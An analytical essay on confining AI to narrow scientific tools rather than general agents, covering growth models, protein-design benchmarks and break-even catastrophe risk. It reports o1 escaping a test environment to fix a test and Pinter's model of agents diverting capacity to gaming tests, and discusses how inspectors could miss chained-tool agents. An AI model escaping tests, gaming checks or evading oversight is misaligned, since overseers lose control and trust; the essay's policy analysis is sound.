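The assumption that agents substitute perfectly for workers probably widens the gap most. The equations let an agent fully replace a surgeon, a plumber or a machine operator, with no extra cost for a robot. If agents could do only cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third of GDP, the remaining tasks would limit output. At their preferred σ of 0.3, even an unlimited number of agents would raise output by at most 78%, unless technology also improved. GDP in the typical simulation is about 1.7 times its level without AI, which is within that limit, but the average across simulations is 3.68 times, so the largest gains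 depend on robots or on very rapid progress in research.

In the simulations, workers and companies in both worlds also adapt without friction. Sytsma's later introduction to the subject, *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth* (2025), acknowledges that adoption may be slow. Slow adoption would reduce the gap by 2045 because agents have much more to add than tools. Electricity shortages would also reduce it, since the simulations don't explicitly limit the power that billions of agents could use.

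The slow fall in the cost of agents in the simulations, by contrast, tends to make the estimated loss too small. If agents became able to do whole jobs and their cost kept falling as fast as Epoch AI has measured, their numbers could grow much faster than in most of the simulations. The gap between tools and agents would then open earlier, so the 2045 cutoff would leave out less of the loss.

### What if tools made research ten times as productive?

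The gap depends heavily on how good narrow tools become. A rough rerun of the Tool World equations assumes that tools multiply research effort by ten from the start. It uses labour force growth of 0.6% a year, investment of 25% of GDP and Sytsma's other main values.

The size of the loss depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Sytsma's exponent of 0.45 implies that doubling research effort would eventually make the level of technology about 3.5 times as high. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses Bloom and colleagues' work to estimate a rise of only about 27%. This lower figure is much closer to the historical evidence, so the table gives results for both Sytsma's printed equation and Bloom and colleagues' β of 3.1.

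| Case | GDP in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|
| Tools in Sytsma's simulations | 1.03 |
| Tools that multiply research by ten, Bloom and colleagues' β | 1.5 |
| Tools that multiply research by ten, Sytsma's printed equation | 2.8 |
| Agents at their median growth rate | 1.7 |
| Agents, average of all simulations | 3.7 |

With the historical estimate, very powerful tools would bring most of the gain that agents bring in a typical simulation. GDP would be about 15% higher with agents than with tools, instead of 65%. With the printed equation, tools would do better than agents do in a typical simulation.

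This is too favourable to tools, because Agent World could use the same tools too. If all of the agents' typical gain came from ordinary work, the agents would add just as much on top of better research, and GDP would still be about 70% higher with them. The true gap should therefore be between 15% and 70%. The lower half of that range seems more likely in Sytsma's model, because the agents' productivity in research affected its results much more than their productivity in ordinary work.

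The rerun shows that the headline gap comes partly from assuming that tools will remain weak until 2045, though narrow tools seem unlikely ever to multiply research by ten, given the bottlenecks that have held back AlphaFold.

### What other models imply

No other major model divides AI into tools and agents in quite this way, but some leave out one of the two. Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025) estimates the effect on productivity by multiplying the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. For example, if AI affected 5% of the economy by value and cut costs there by 14%, productivity would rise by 0.7%. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* gives his estimate as 0.71% over ten years.

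Sytsma notes that Acemoglu's estimate of 0.10 to 0.16 percentage points of extra annual growth is close to Tool World's 0.2. But the two models count different benefits, so the agreement gives less support to either estimate than it might seem to. Acemoglu's gain comes from doing ordinary tasks more cheaply, while Tool World's comes entirely from research. A country that used tools for both could reasonably expect the sum of the two gains, about 0.3 points a year, or roughly 7% more GDP after 20 years.

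Korinek and colleagues allow for AI to take over more cognitive work than Acemoglu does. Their study comes from the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, which sells AI agents. In their three scenarios, American GDP in 2030 is 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% higher than it would be without AI. In the most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then, and the economy grows by 15% a year.

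Faster research accounts for very little of this. It raises labour productivity by well under 1% in all three scenarios, and even in the most extreme one it makes the stock of ideas only 0.6% larger by 2030. If we treat this gain as the benefit of a tools-only approach, Korinek and colleagues' model suggests that confining AI to science would lose nearly all of its economic benefit in the first few years. However, they assume that AI does not change the share of GDP that goes to research, so research spending grows only in proportion to the economy. A tool that made researchers much more productive would bring a larger benefit, though its discoveries would still take years to spread.

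Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models nearly the opposite of confinement. Investment in computing and AI research lets AI take over more and more ordinary work, but AI doesn't speed up science outside its own field. A rule that allowed only scientific tools would therefore bring no benefit in this model. During automation, world output grows by roughly 6% to 60% a year, which is 2 to 20 times its historical rate of about 3%.

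GATE also produces large gains long before AI can do everything. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that growth may exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. When the model includes three obstacles, including displaced workers who never find other jobs, growth falls to 12% a year with 40% of tasks automated. These results suggest that partial automation of ordinary work could be very valuable, even though partial use of agents in research adds little in Sytsma's simulations. They also strengthen the case for a plan that permits narrow AI throughout the economy.

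Growth that fast could not last without further automation. GATE's default setting corresponds to a σ of about 0.6. At that value, by the formula for free tasks, making 30% of labour tasks free would raise output at most 2.5 times, even with enough extra capital. Output growing at 20% a year would reach that limit in about five years.

GATE's exact numbers are also hard to believe. Its default forecast is 23% growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves call extremely unlikely. Its recommended spending on AI for 2025 is $25 trillion, while Epoch AI found in 2026 that actual capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year. The model also assumes that AI without a body can replace people in every task.

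| Model | What AI does | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Lowers the cost of some ordinary tasks | 0.7% higher productivity after 10 years |
| Sytsma, tools | Helps researchers | 3% higher GDP after 20 years |
| Korinek and colleagues | Takes over cognitive tasks | 1.6% to 32% higher GDP by 2030 |
| Sytsma, agents | Does any job, including research | GDP typically 1.7 times as high after 20 years, and 3.7 times on average |
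| Epoch AI, GATE | Gradually takes over all ordinary work | Growth of 6% to 60% a year during automation |

The estimated gains from modest tools are all small, while estimates for agents range from a slight gain to faster growth than any country has ever had. Disagreement about the loss from confinement is therefore mostly about what agents could do, especially whether they could replace physical labour. If tools could multiply research several times, their value would become almost as uncertain as that of agents.

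## Can narrow tools stay competitive, stay narrow and stay safe?

Estimates of the benefit lost to confinement assume a stable line between tools and agents. In Sytsma's Tool World, for example, nobody secretly builds an agent or uses a tool to cause a catastrophe. A real rule would have to account for general models that may overtake specialised ones, programmers who can combine several tools into something like an agent, and tools that are dangerous on their own.

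### General and specialised models on the same task

Protein design allows an unusually direct comparison between systems, because a laboratory can test designs from any of them in the same way. The usual task is to design a binder, a small protein that attaches to a chosen target protein. Researchers produce the designed proteins and measure the hit rate, which is the share that attach to the target.

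OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, reports that GPT-6.2, a general model, designed binders for all five targets by reasoning and writing code. Of its 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) attached to their targets. Specialised models did part of the work, so GPT-6.2 alone might have done worse. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, GPT-6.2 proposed the shapes, a program called SolubleMPNN chose the amino acids, and two others filtered the candidates.

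The usual benchmark is RFdiffusion, a specialised program from 2023. Its original paper reported a hit rate of 19%, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). *De novo design of protein structure and function with RFdiffusion* notes that earlier campaigns had to screen many thousands of designs, so this was a big advance at the time. Reported rates for newer programs are much higher. *SeedProteo* (2025), from ByteDance, reports 70% to 80% on two targets, and *ProteoCraft* (2026) reports 29 hits out of 35 on PD-L1, a target of several cancer drugs.

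Anthropic tried a different combination, in which its general models ran specialised programs. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) reports that 354 of 1,320 designs attached to their targets.

| Source of the designs | Kind of system | Targets | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2, with specialised help | General | 5 | 11% |
| RFdiffusion (2023) | Specialised | 5 | 19% |
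| Specialised programs that Claude ran | Specialised, with an agent in charge | 15 | 27% |
| SeedProteo | Specialised | 2 | 70% to 80% |
| ProteoCraft | Specialised | PD-L1 only | 83% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because hit rates depend heavily on the target. With the same programs, Claude's hit rate was 80% on one target and zero on another. According to *Structure‐based computational design of antibody mimetics*, only three of RFdiffusion's five targets were also among OpenAI's. The type of molecule matters too. *Evaluating BindCraft for Generative Design of High-Affinity Peptides* used a specialised program to design short peptides instead of small proteins for PD-L1, and none of them attached. Laboratories also differ in what they count as a hit, and *ProtDBench* (2026) warns that it is unclear how much of the reported differences comes from the models and how much from the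 way people evaluate them.

OpenAI and Anthropic tested designs against four of the same targets, which removes one of these problems. On those four, at least 153 of the 360 designs from Claude's specialised programs attached, or more than 40%. Only 17 of OpenAI's did, which would be about 7% if the company tested equal numbers against each target. The specialised programs have a large lead on this task, even allowing for differences in budgets and laboratory methods.

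General models do better on some other tasks. In a computer test of placing small molecules against proteins, GPT-6.2 scored 93%, compared with 50% for the specialised DiffDock-L. OpenAI's best internal model also beat RFdiffusion by 43.7% to 27.8% at designing proteins around a required piece of structure, although GPT-6.2 itself scored slightly below RFdiffusion. But the internal model was much worse than the specialised ESMFold2 at predicting a protein's whole structure from its amino-acid sequence, averaging 0.38 against 0.93 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

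OpenAI acknowledges that some of its scores may partly reflect memory, because the test structures were public. Beating RFdiffusion also no longer means beating the best specialised program. *Latent-X* (2025) reported higher hit rates for its own model than for RFdiffusion under identical conditions. For now, narrow tools are competitive in protein design, which has plenty of data and a clear measure of success, but they may do much worse in fields that have neither.

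### Do good narrow tools need general models?

The best narrow tools for protein design mostly didn't come out of general models, so a rule against general models should do little to make them worse. RFdiffusion was developed from RoseTTAFold, a program for predicting protein structures, and its developers didn't need a chatbot to build it. All the design programs that Claude used were specialised and open-source, so researchers could keep using and improving them under confinement.

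Combining a general model with a specialised one can even make the general model worse. In *Calpha*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen, a general language model, to pass information about a protein to a specialised program that produces the protein's structure. Afterwards, Qwen's accuracy on 350 general questions dropped from 77.4% to 70.3%. A larger model might lose less, but the result suggests that a specialised model can provide a specialised skill with fewer drawbacks than a retrained general model.

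By contrast, OpenAI built GPT-4b micro, a narrow model for designing proteins, from a scaled-down version of GPT-4o, a general model, to use what that model had already learned. This approach should matter most where the evidence is in written papers, such as in working out which protein causes a disease. Aguirre's plan, which permits general systems that answer questions, would allow it. Strict confinement would rule it out unless developers could still train general models as a starting point for narrow ones, and the general models would then be available for other uses.

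Anthropic's test also gives some idea of what an agent adds to good narrow tools. Claude started from a 16,000-word protocol with no advice about where binders should attach to any particular target. It read about the targets, installed the programs, chose where each binder should attach and delivered 30 ranked designs per target within 24 to 48 hours. People chose the targets, paid for up to $50,000 of computation for a campaign against 14 of them, and ordered the laboratory tests.

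The agent seems to have contributed mainly labour. Its ranking of the designs helped predict which would attach, but no better than the specialised programs' own confidence scores did. Claude had higher hit rates than design competitions on four of six targets. On RBX1, for instance, 28 of its 90 designs attached, against 9 of 245 competition entries. However, non-experts could enter the competitions, and Claude could read the results of four of them before it started. Shanehsazzadeh did not run a matching campaign with human experts and does not claim that Claude would beat one.

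So a country with only narrow tools could probably make equally good binders, but for far fewer targets at once, because experts would have to run every campaign. Adaptyv, one of the two laboratories that measured the designs, says that setting up a structure-prediction program could once take hours of fixing obscure errors, but that anyone scientifically curious can now run such a campaign from a laptop in a few weeks for a couple of thousand dollars. Adaptyv sells the tests, so it has an interest in making the work sound easy.

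### The pressure to add autonomy

Even if narrow tools remain good, people may not keep them narrow. The writer Gwern Branwen makes the best-known case for this in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which argues that users prefer results to advice and that developers get better results from systems that can act.

Part of the argument is that human oversight is a bottleneck. The better a trading program gets, the more its owner gains by removing the person who oversees each decision. Eventually the person may add nothing. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, good players once improved on the programs' suggestions. From around 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, even misplaced mouse clicks.

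Gwern also argues that a system learns more from the same effort if it can choose what to learn from, and this would hold even if human time were unlimited. A medical trial that checks its results as they arrive can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed trial would need. Similarly, an AI system can do better by choosing which examples to train on, how long to spend on a problem or which experiment to run next. Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always imitate a tool by only answering questions.

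*Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026) gives some support to the point about experiments. Its agents designed aptamers, short strands of genetic material that attach to a target, and used each round of laboratory results to plan the next. For the protein myoglobin, the hit rate was 10% in the first round, 4% in the second and 34% in the third. For thrombin, it rose from zero to 42%. Prediction programs that had not seen the new results could not have replaced the laboratory rounds. But this mainly confirms that experimental data is valuable, and a bounded program might have planned the rounds nearly as well, as with Ginkgo's protein recipes.

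That is also the main weakness of Gwern's case as an argument against confinement. Most of the choices Gwern describes involve very little autonomy, and a program that stops a trial early is far from being able to run a company. A rule could allow such choices and still forbid general agents. The proof doesn't establish how much better the agent would be, and in protein-structure prediction the gap could be close to zero. It also leaves out the cost of training one system to do everything.

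*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that developers can't simply choose to build tools, because training AI systems to be more effective also makes them behave more like agents. Its examples include OpenAI's o1, which got out of a test environment to fix a broken test. That argument is a good reason to distrust a general model labelled a tool, but it is much less of a concern for a program that can only output the shape of a protein.

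The economic pressure to remove human approval varies a lot between fields. Suppose that designing a set of binders takes 300 decisions, and a person spends ten minutes approving each one. Approval then adds 50 hours to a campaign that an agent could finish in 48. But the laboratory tests take a couple of weeks, and a drug would then need years of trials, so skipping approval would get the drug to patients only slightly sooner. In software there may be no other slow step, so removing the person could double the speed of the whole project.

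Confinement is likely to be hardest to enforce when it gives up the most benefit, because whatever a country loses by obeying the rule is roughly what someone else could gain by breaking it. If agents would make an economy only 3% richer over twenty years, few governments would risk much to have them. If agents would make it 65% richer, as in Sytsma's typical simulation, the temptation to break the rule would be very strong and would grow each year.

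### Bounded services and predictors without goals

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, has proposed a way to get broad capability without a general agent. In his AI services model, which he set out at length in 2019, society relies on many AI services, each with a bounded task. One might translate documents and another design circuits, while others help engineers build new services. Together they could do most of what a general agent could, but none would need broad, long-term goals.

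This agrees with the task model, in which enough narrow tools can be worth as much as one agent. It also answers part of Gwern's case, because a company that can buy a good service for each job has less reason to want one system that does them all. But Drexler's services extend far beyond science, and some can act on their own within their tasks, so a rule that permitted only scientific tools would exclude most of them.

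The hardest part is deciding which services to use, in what order, and what to do when one fails. People can make these decisions, but their time then limits how much the services can achieve. If another service makes them, the collection begins to resemble an agent. Drexler accepts that concerns about agents are important. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as writing that their importance is "assumed, not debated".

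Bengio and colleagues answer Gwern more directly in their case for predictors without goals. A predictor could estimate which experiment researchers would learn most from, and people could then decide whether to run it. Researchers would keep much of the benefit of well-chosen experiments, although they would have to do the choosing and waiting themselves. That seems a small drawback in a field where experiments are slow.

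But a user can do something dangerous with a predictor even if it has no goals. *Tools want to become agents* describes someone who asks a planning tool for the best way to use all their resources. The AI is one of those resources, probably the most powerful, so the best plan may be to let it act. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* replies that this is hardly a reason to give up on tools, since people could also use the methods behind any safe AI to build an unsafe one. I find this reply convincing as far as research goes, but a government that relies on confinement still has to stop people from turning tools into agents.

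### How a chain of tools becomes an agent

Chaining tools together takes little skill. A short script can send the output of a shape-design program to a program that picks amino acids, send the result to a structure predictor, and repeat the cycle until the score stops rising. This chain is automatic but still narrow, because it improves one measured quantity and stops if anything unexpected happens. If a general language model replaces the script, it can read papers, repair broken software, divide up the work and change the plan. Claude's campaigns worked this way. About two-thirds of the protocol covered matters unrelated to proteins, such as budgets, deadlines, checks and the supervision of sub-agents.

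An inspector who examined only the scientific programs in those campaigns would have found narrow tools and missed the agent. Finding it would require examining the whole system, and no single measurement would be enough.

| What inspectors measure | What they would catch | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used in training | Large new general models | Chains built from small or existing models |
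| Range of tasks each model can do | General models sold as scientific tools | Narrow programs joined by an outside coordinator |
| Steps taken without a person | Long unattended runs | Reviewers who approve everything unread |
| Access to money, networks and laboratories | Systems that can act directly | People who carry out a system's instructions by hand |

Requests approved without being read may be the hardest of these to deal with. During Claude's campaigns, an operator watched the accounts, approved requests for access and sometimes told the system to resume after a crash. The operator made no scientific decisions, but a rule that required only human involvement might count this as supervision. Gwern describes a similar problem in American drone warfare, where a shortage of pilots and the pressure of operations were gradually turning human control into a formality. Inspectors would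 need to know how long reviewers spent on each decision and how often they refused.

Enforcement would be easiest where an activity is large or physical. Governments can find big data centres, and they could track AI chips as Scher and colleagues propose. A protein design does nothing until a laboratory makes it, so the law could require laboratories to get a named person's approval for every order. The current trend is away from such approval, and Adaptyv already accepts designs directly from AI agents through its programming interface. Purely digital work has no such checkpoint, so anyone who has downloaded an open general model could keep using it as a coordinator at home, even if a later law banned it.

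### Misuse of narrow biological tools

Some biological tools would be dangerous even if nobody turned them into agents. A program that helps researchers design useful proteins might also help someone looking for harmful ones, and the request may not show which the user is doing. Once a developer releases such a program as open source, they can't see who uses it or take it back.

Misuse faces bottlenecks too, because designs made on a computer often fail in reality. In Claude's campaigns, only 4 of 210 designs for the three least successful targets attached, and the confidence scores had done little to predict this. Attaching to a target is only the first of many properties that a working molecule needs. A malicious user would therefore need a laboratory, materials and practical skill, but not the permission and long clinical trials that slow down medicine.

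General agents could supply some of the missing expertise. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested a general OpenAI model with the company's biological content filters switched off, before the model's limited release in June 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says the model scored higher than any earlier one on three of four tests of biological knowledge, and excelled at running protein-design workflows and reproducing published biological AI tools. So a person with such a model might not need to know how to use the narrow tools, or even to have them.

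General agents and narrow tools thus complement each other in misuse as well as in research. Forbidding the agents should make the tools less dangerous, because fewer people could use the tools well. But SecureBio assessed a general model, so its results don't show how much risk would remain if people had only the tools. Some risk would clearly remain, since trained biologists can use the tools without an agent.

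A narrow tool is harder to control in one respect. OpenAI runs its general models on its own computers, where it can filter requests and close accounts, but the developer of a design program can do neither once someone has downloaded it. Governments could restrict access to the most dangerous programs, or require companies that make DNA to screen their orders. Both measures would be worth having with or without confinement, though restricting access would also slow down some honest researchers and so add a little to the benefit lost.

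### What each failure does to the trade

These problems change how much safety society gets for the benefits it gives up. Suppose, purely for illustration, that confinement would cost 10% of income, and that the chance of a catastrophe is 3% with agents and tools together and 0.5% with tools alone. If confinement works as planned, it removes 2.5 percentage points of risk, at a cost of 4% of income per point.

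| Case | Income lost | Risk removed, in percentage points | Income lost per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confinement works as planned | 10% | 2.5 | 4% |
| Tools are weaker than expected | 20% | 2.5 | 8% |
| Evasion brings back 40% of the risk from agents | 10% | 1.5 | 7% |
| Tools alone carry a risk of 1.5% instead of 0.5% | 10% | 1.5 | 7% |
| All three happen | 20% | 0.9 | 22% |

Each failure alone roughly doubles the benefit lost for each unit of safety gained, and all three together multiply it by more than five. Evasion also makes the losses uneven, because the people and countries that obey the rule lose the benefits of agents, while those that break it keep some of those benefits and expose everyone to the danger.

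A government could reduce evasion by banning every general language model, which would remove the most convenient way to coordinate narrow tools. But the ban would also prevent developers from building those tools from a general model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4b micro, and the tools might be weaker. A looser rule would allow better tools but leave more material for people who want to build agents.

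A ban would probably also get easier to evade over time. If the cost of a given level of AI performance keeps falling 13-fold a year, as Epoch AI has measured, a job that costs $100,000 to compute today will cost about $45 in three years. Inspectors who watch only large data centres would miss it. A ban lasting a few years could rely mainly on controlling chips and big training runs, but a permanent one would eventually have to cover ordinary computers.

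## How much risk would justify giving up the gains?

In the example at the end of the last section, confinement cost 10% of income and removed 2.5 percentage points of risk if it worked as planned. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much income a given reduction in the risk of catastrophe is worth. We can estimate this from the value that economists put on a year of life, and then calculate the break-even risk, which is the probability of catastrophe at which the expected gain from general agents equals the expected loss.

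### The break-even rule

Suppose a catastrophe would kill everyone, and count death as zero welfare. If agents bring the catastrophe with probability p and tools bring it with probability q, agents are worth deploying only if

(1 − p) / (1 − q) > welfare with tools / welfare with agents

When tools carry no risk, q is zero and the break-even p is 1 minus the ratio on the right. When tools carry some risk, the break-even p rises by almost the same amount, because only the risk that agents add matters.

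In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Charles Jones, who also writes about weak links, values a year of life at about $250,000, the same figure as in the earlier health example. That is three times the yearly income in that example, but about six times the $40,000 that the average American consumes in a year.

Let c be consumption with agents divided by consumption with tools. Welfare per year is then

- 6 + ln c, if γ = 1 (log utility)
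- 7 − 1/c, if γ = 2
- 6.5 − 1/(2c²), if γ = 3

All three equal 6 when c is 1. As in Sytsma's calculations, γ measures aversion to risk. It also sets how quickly extra income loses value. At γ = 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount of welfare. At γ = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and at γ = 3, a quarter as much.

If agents make people 3.6 times richer, roughly the average gap in Sytsma's simulations, welfare under log utility rises from 6 to 6 + ln(3.6) ≈ 7.28. The break-even risk is then 1 − 6/7.28, or 18%.

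| Income with agents, relative to tools | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.03 times | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 1.2 times | 2.9% | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| 1.65 times | 7.7% | 6.2% | 5.0% |
| 3.6 times | 18% | 11% | 7% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 14% | 8% |

γ hardly affects the acceptable risk when the gains are small, but determines it when they are enormous. With log utility (γ = 1), unlimited wealth would justify any risk short of certain death. Jones finds that unappealing and notes that much of the economic literature uses values of γ above 1. At γ = 2, someone who already has a comfortable life should refuse a 15% chance of death even for unlimited wealth.

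Under this rule with γ = 2, losing 10% of income, as in the earlier example, is justified if confinement removes at least about 1.6 percentage points of risk. Confinement removes 2.5 points in that example, so it is worthwhile. In the example's worst case, it removes only 0.9 points but would need to remove about 3.2 to justify the lost income.

A catastrophe that left survivors would raise the break-even risk. If the catastrophe halved welfare instead of reducing it to zero, the 11% in the table would become about 19%.

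### Why bottlenecks lower the acceptable risk

Bottlenecks reduce what agents can add, so they also reduce the risk worth taking. In the earlier example of free cognitive work, output rises by less than a fifth if displaced workers stay idle, which gives a break-even risk of about 2.6% at γ = 2. If they all move to the remaining tasks, the break-even risk is about 7%.

An economist who expects laboratories, factories and permits to limit what AI agents can achieve for decades should tolerate less risk from those agents than an enthusiast does, because the expected gains are smaller. Such a sceptic can still favour deployment, but only by arguing that the risk is also very small.

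That argument is often reasonable. An agent that needs people to build its power stations and run its factories has less to gain from harming them and is less able to replace them. The argument is weaker for deliberate misuse, since weak links may make that danger arrive sooner. Jones points out that the worlds where AI raises living standards most are probably also those where it is most dangerous. Estimates of gains and risks should therefore come from the same scenario, because pairing the largest growth forecast with the lowest risk forecast, or the reverse, can produce almost any answer.

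### Jones's dilemma

In Jones's first model, society chooses how long to run an AI system that raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. He calls the risk figures "completely made up". A year of life is initially worth six times a year's consumption, so the 1% risk is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption. This is less than the 10% gain, so society should run the system. As people get richer, however, each year of life becomes worth more relative to consumption. Society should stop when a year of life is worth ten times consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

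With log utility, society should stop after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and the total risk of extinction is 33%. At γ = 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk is 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the cost starts at 12% and society should never switch the system on.

The second model is closer to the choice between tools and agents, because all the risk comes once, at deployment. It assumes that without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. The table shows the highest risk worth taking.

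| What AI brings | γ near 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 27% |
| Infinite consumption and half the death rate | 95% | 30% | 27% |

At γ = 2, permanent growth of 10% justifies less risk than the single 3.6-fold gain in the previous table. People in this model would become rich anyway at 2% growth, so AI mostly makes them rich sooner. If agents raised growth to only 4.6%, the median for GDP in Sytsma's simulations, Jones's formula would give a cutoff of about 3%.

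Longer life changes the answer much more than extra income does. A second car is worth less than the first, but an extra year of life is about as valuable as the year before it. Jones says that longer life and extinction are "in the same units", since both change life expectancy. Someone who would live to 200 if all went well might rationally accept a one-in-four chance of dying now.

The 29% cutoff depends mostly on the extreme assumption that AI doubles life expectancy. If AI lengthened lives by only 5%, the cutoff with 10% growth and γ = 2 would rise from 4.9% to about 7%. Jones also compares AI with an economy in which mortality never improves, whereas narrow tools could save lives too. If tools alone achieved half of the reduction in the death rate, the cutoff for agents would drop from 29% to about 18%. If tools achieved all of it, the cutoff would be about 4%. The health case for accepting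 a large risk therefore depends on agents curing people whom tools would not, and long trials and slow biology make that very hard to predict.

Caring more about future generations can lower or raise the cutoff for acceptable risk, depending on what AI does. If AI only makes people richer, the cutoff falls toward zero, because extinction destroys so much. If AI also halves the death rate, Jones finds that the cutoff can exceed 90%, since every later generation would live longer too. But the only choice in this model is to deploy AI now or never. If people could deploy it a century later with less risk, nearly all of those later generations would still get the longer lives. Jones accepts that waiting may be best as long as it can still reduce the risk.

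### Adopting agents gradually

A country could allow AI agents into one industry at a time instead of banning them or releasing them everywhere. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy that can switch each industry from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows at the start whether the new technology will turn out to be disastrous. If it does, some industries that have switched cannot switch back.

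In their numerical example, the technology initially has a 20% chance of ever causing a disaster, which, if one is coming, would take 20 years to arrive on average. Damage is one to five times the output of an affected industry, and half of the industries that have adopted the technology cannot stop using it. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, and by their formula the 20% falls to about 8% after 20 such years and 3% after 40.

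The best policy in the example is to adopt the technology slowly, then faster as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it raises growth to 3.8%. Slower adoption is better when growth is faster because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and because a few years' delay takes away relatively little of the value of a fast-growing future. If the damage is smaller than the benefit, faster growth instead favours wider adoption.

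The model assumes that society learns about the danger at the same speed however few industries use the technology, which may make waiting look better than it is. If most of the learning came from use, people would learn very little from forty years of near-total abstention. Acemoglu and Lensman leave learning from use for later research, but it matters a great deal for confinement, because a rule that forbids general agents even in supervised trials would cut off much of the evidence that could justify lifting it.

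They also propose a "sandbox", in which the government bans the new technology from the most dangerous industries until a set date and allows it elsewhere. This would recover some of the gains that strict confinement gives up. But a sandbox suits a chemical process better than a general agent, because a company could copy the agent from its accounts department to its biology laboratory in seconds.

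### Why companies would take too much risk

A company's break-even risk is higher than society's. Suppose a company expects to earn $1 billion from an agent that adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying $100 trillion of output. The expected damage is $10 billion, ten times the profit, but nearly all of it would fall on other people, so the company will deploy the agent even if its managers know the odds.

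Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, asks whether markets would restrain misbehaving agents. In the model, companies buy AI capacity, and their agents divide it between useful work and an unauthorised task. A software agent might, for example, work on passing tests instead of writing software that works. The owner knows this but can't prevent it. A loss that hits every company becomes more likely as agents across the economy divert more capacity.

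Markets partly limit how much capacity agents divert from useful work. When agents do less useful work, companies want fewer employees and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes the remaining useful AI work more profitable, so an agent that gives some weight to profit will do more of it. But a higher risk of a common loss weakens this effect, because the loss would reduce the company's profit without reducing the agent's test score. Together, these effects can leave an economy stuck with high diversion. In one example, the same economy can settle with agents diverting about 3% of their capacity or 87% of it, depending on what everyone expects.

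In this economy, companies overinvest in AI because each is too small to affect wages or the common risk by itself, so it ignores both when deciding how much to buy. When all of them buy more, wages rise, useful AI work becomes less profitable and agents divert more. That raises the risk of the common loss, which encourages still more diversion. A small cut in every company's AI capacity would therefore make people better off.

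This conclusion does not hold in general, since Pinter finds the opposite in an example with two industries. Adding AI to the device industry makes software relatively scarce, which raises its price and draws software agents back to useful work. Total diversion falls, which means companies had been investing too little in devices. Pinter also asked leading AI models for plausible values, and their central answers implied little diversion "for now", though opinions from AI models are weak evidence about AI misbehaviour.

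None of this supports a ban by itself. A tax could make companies pay for the risk they create, and Pinter finds that a small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can also help. Strict liability of the kind Aguirre proposes would also make companies pay, but no court can collect damages after an extinction, so companies have to be charged for the worst risks in advance. Charges can also deter useful work. Gans (2024) cites research in which patents on medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability, and a vague law against agents might similarly discourage people from building harmless tools.

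### A pause and a permanent ban

The break-even table applies to a permanent ban. A temporary ban gives up much less, so a much smaller reduction in risk can justify it.

Suppose agents would make people 3.6 times richer at once, γ is 2, and people discount the future by 2% a year. The break-even risk for a permanent ban on agents is then 11%. If the actual risk is 5%, a permanent ban would be a mistake, but a ten-year ban would still be worthwhile if safety research meanwhile cut the risk to less than about 3.7%.

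The delay is useful only if the risk falls. If the risk stayed at 5%, people would wait ten years and then face the same gamble. Houlden (2024) extends Jones's model from *The AI Dilemma* by adding safety progress during a pause. After Houlden corrected a coding error in August 2025, the extended model showed that pausing is best in some cases where the first version had not.

Waiting a year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least about 0.17 percentage points. This assumes that a year without agents costs about 40% of a year's income, as in a typical RAND simulation, and that an average life is worth 240 years' consumption, or six years' consumption for each of 40 remaining years. This threshold is low, but the calculation leaves out everyone whom agents might have cured.

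### Deaths during the delay

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the dangers of advanced AI widely known, treats these deaths as central to deciding how much risk to accept. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient.

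His simplest model gives people an average of 40 more years without superintelligence. If it arrives safely and keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they can expect about 1,400. Launching it raises life expectancy if

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below 97%. This is the break-even rule again, with years of life in place of income.

The 97% comes almost entirely from the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the same formula would give 33%, and if it added four years, the formula would give 9%. The formula also treats 1,400 years as 35 times as good as 40. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, and he adjusts for this in later versions of the model.

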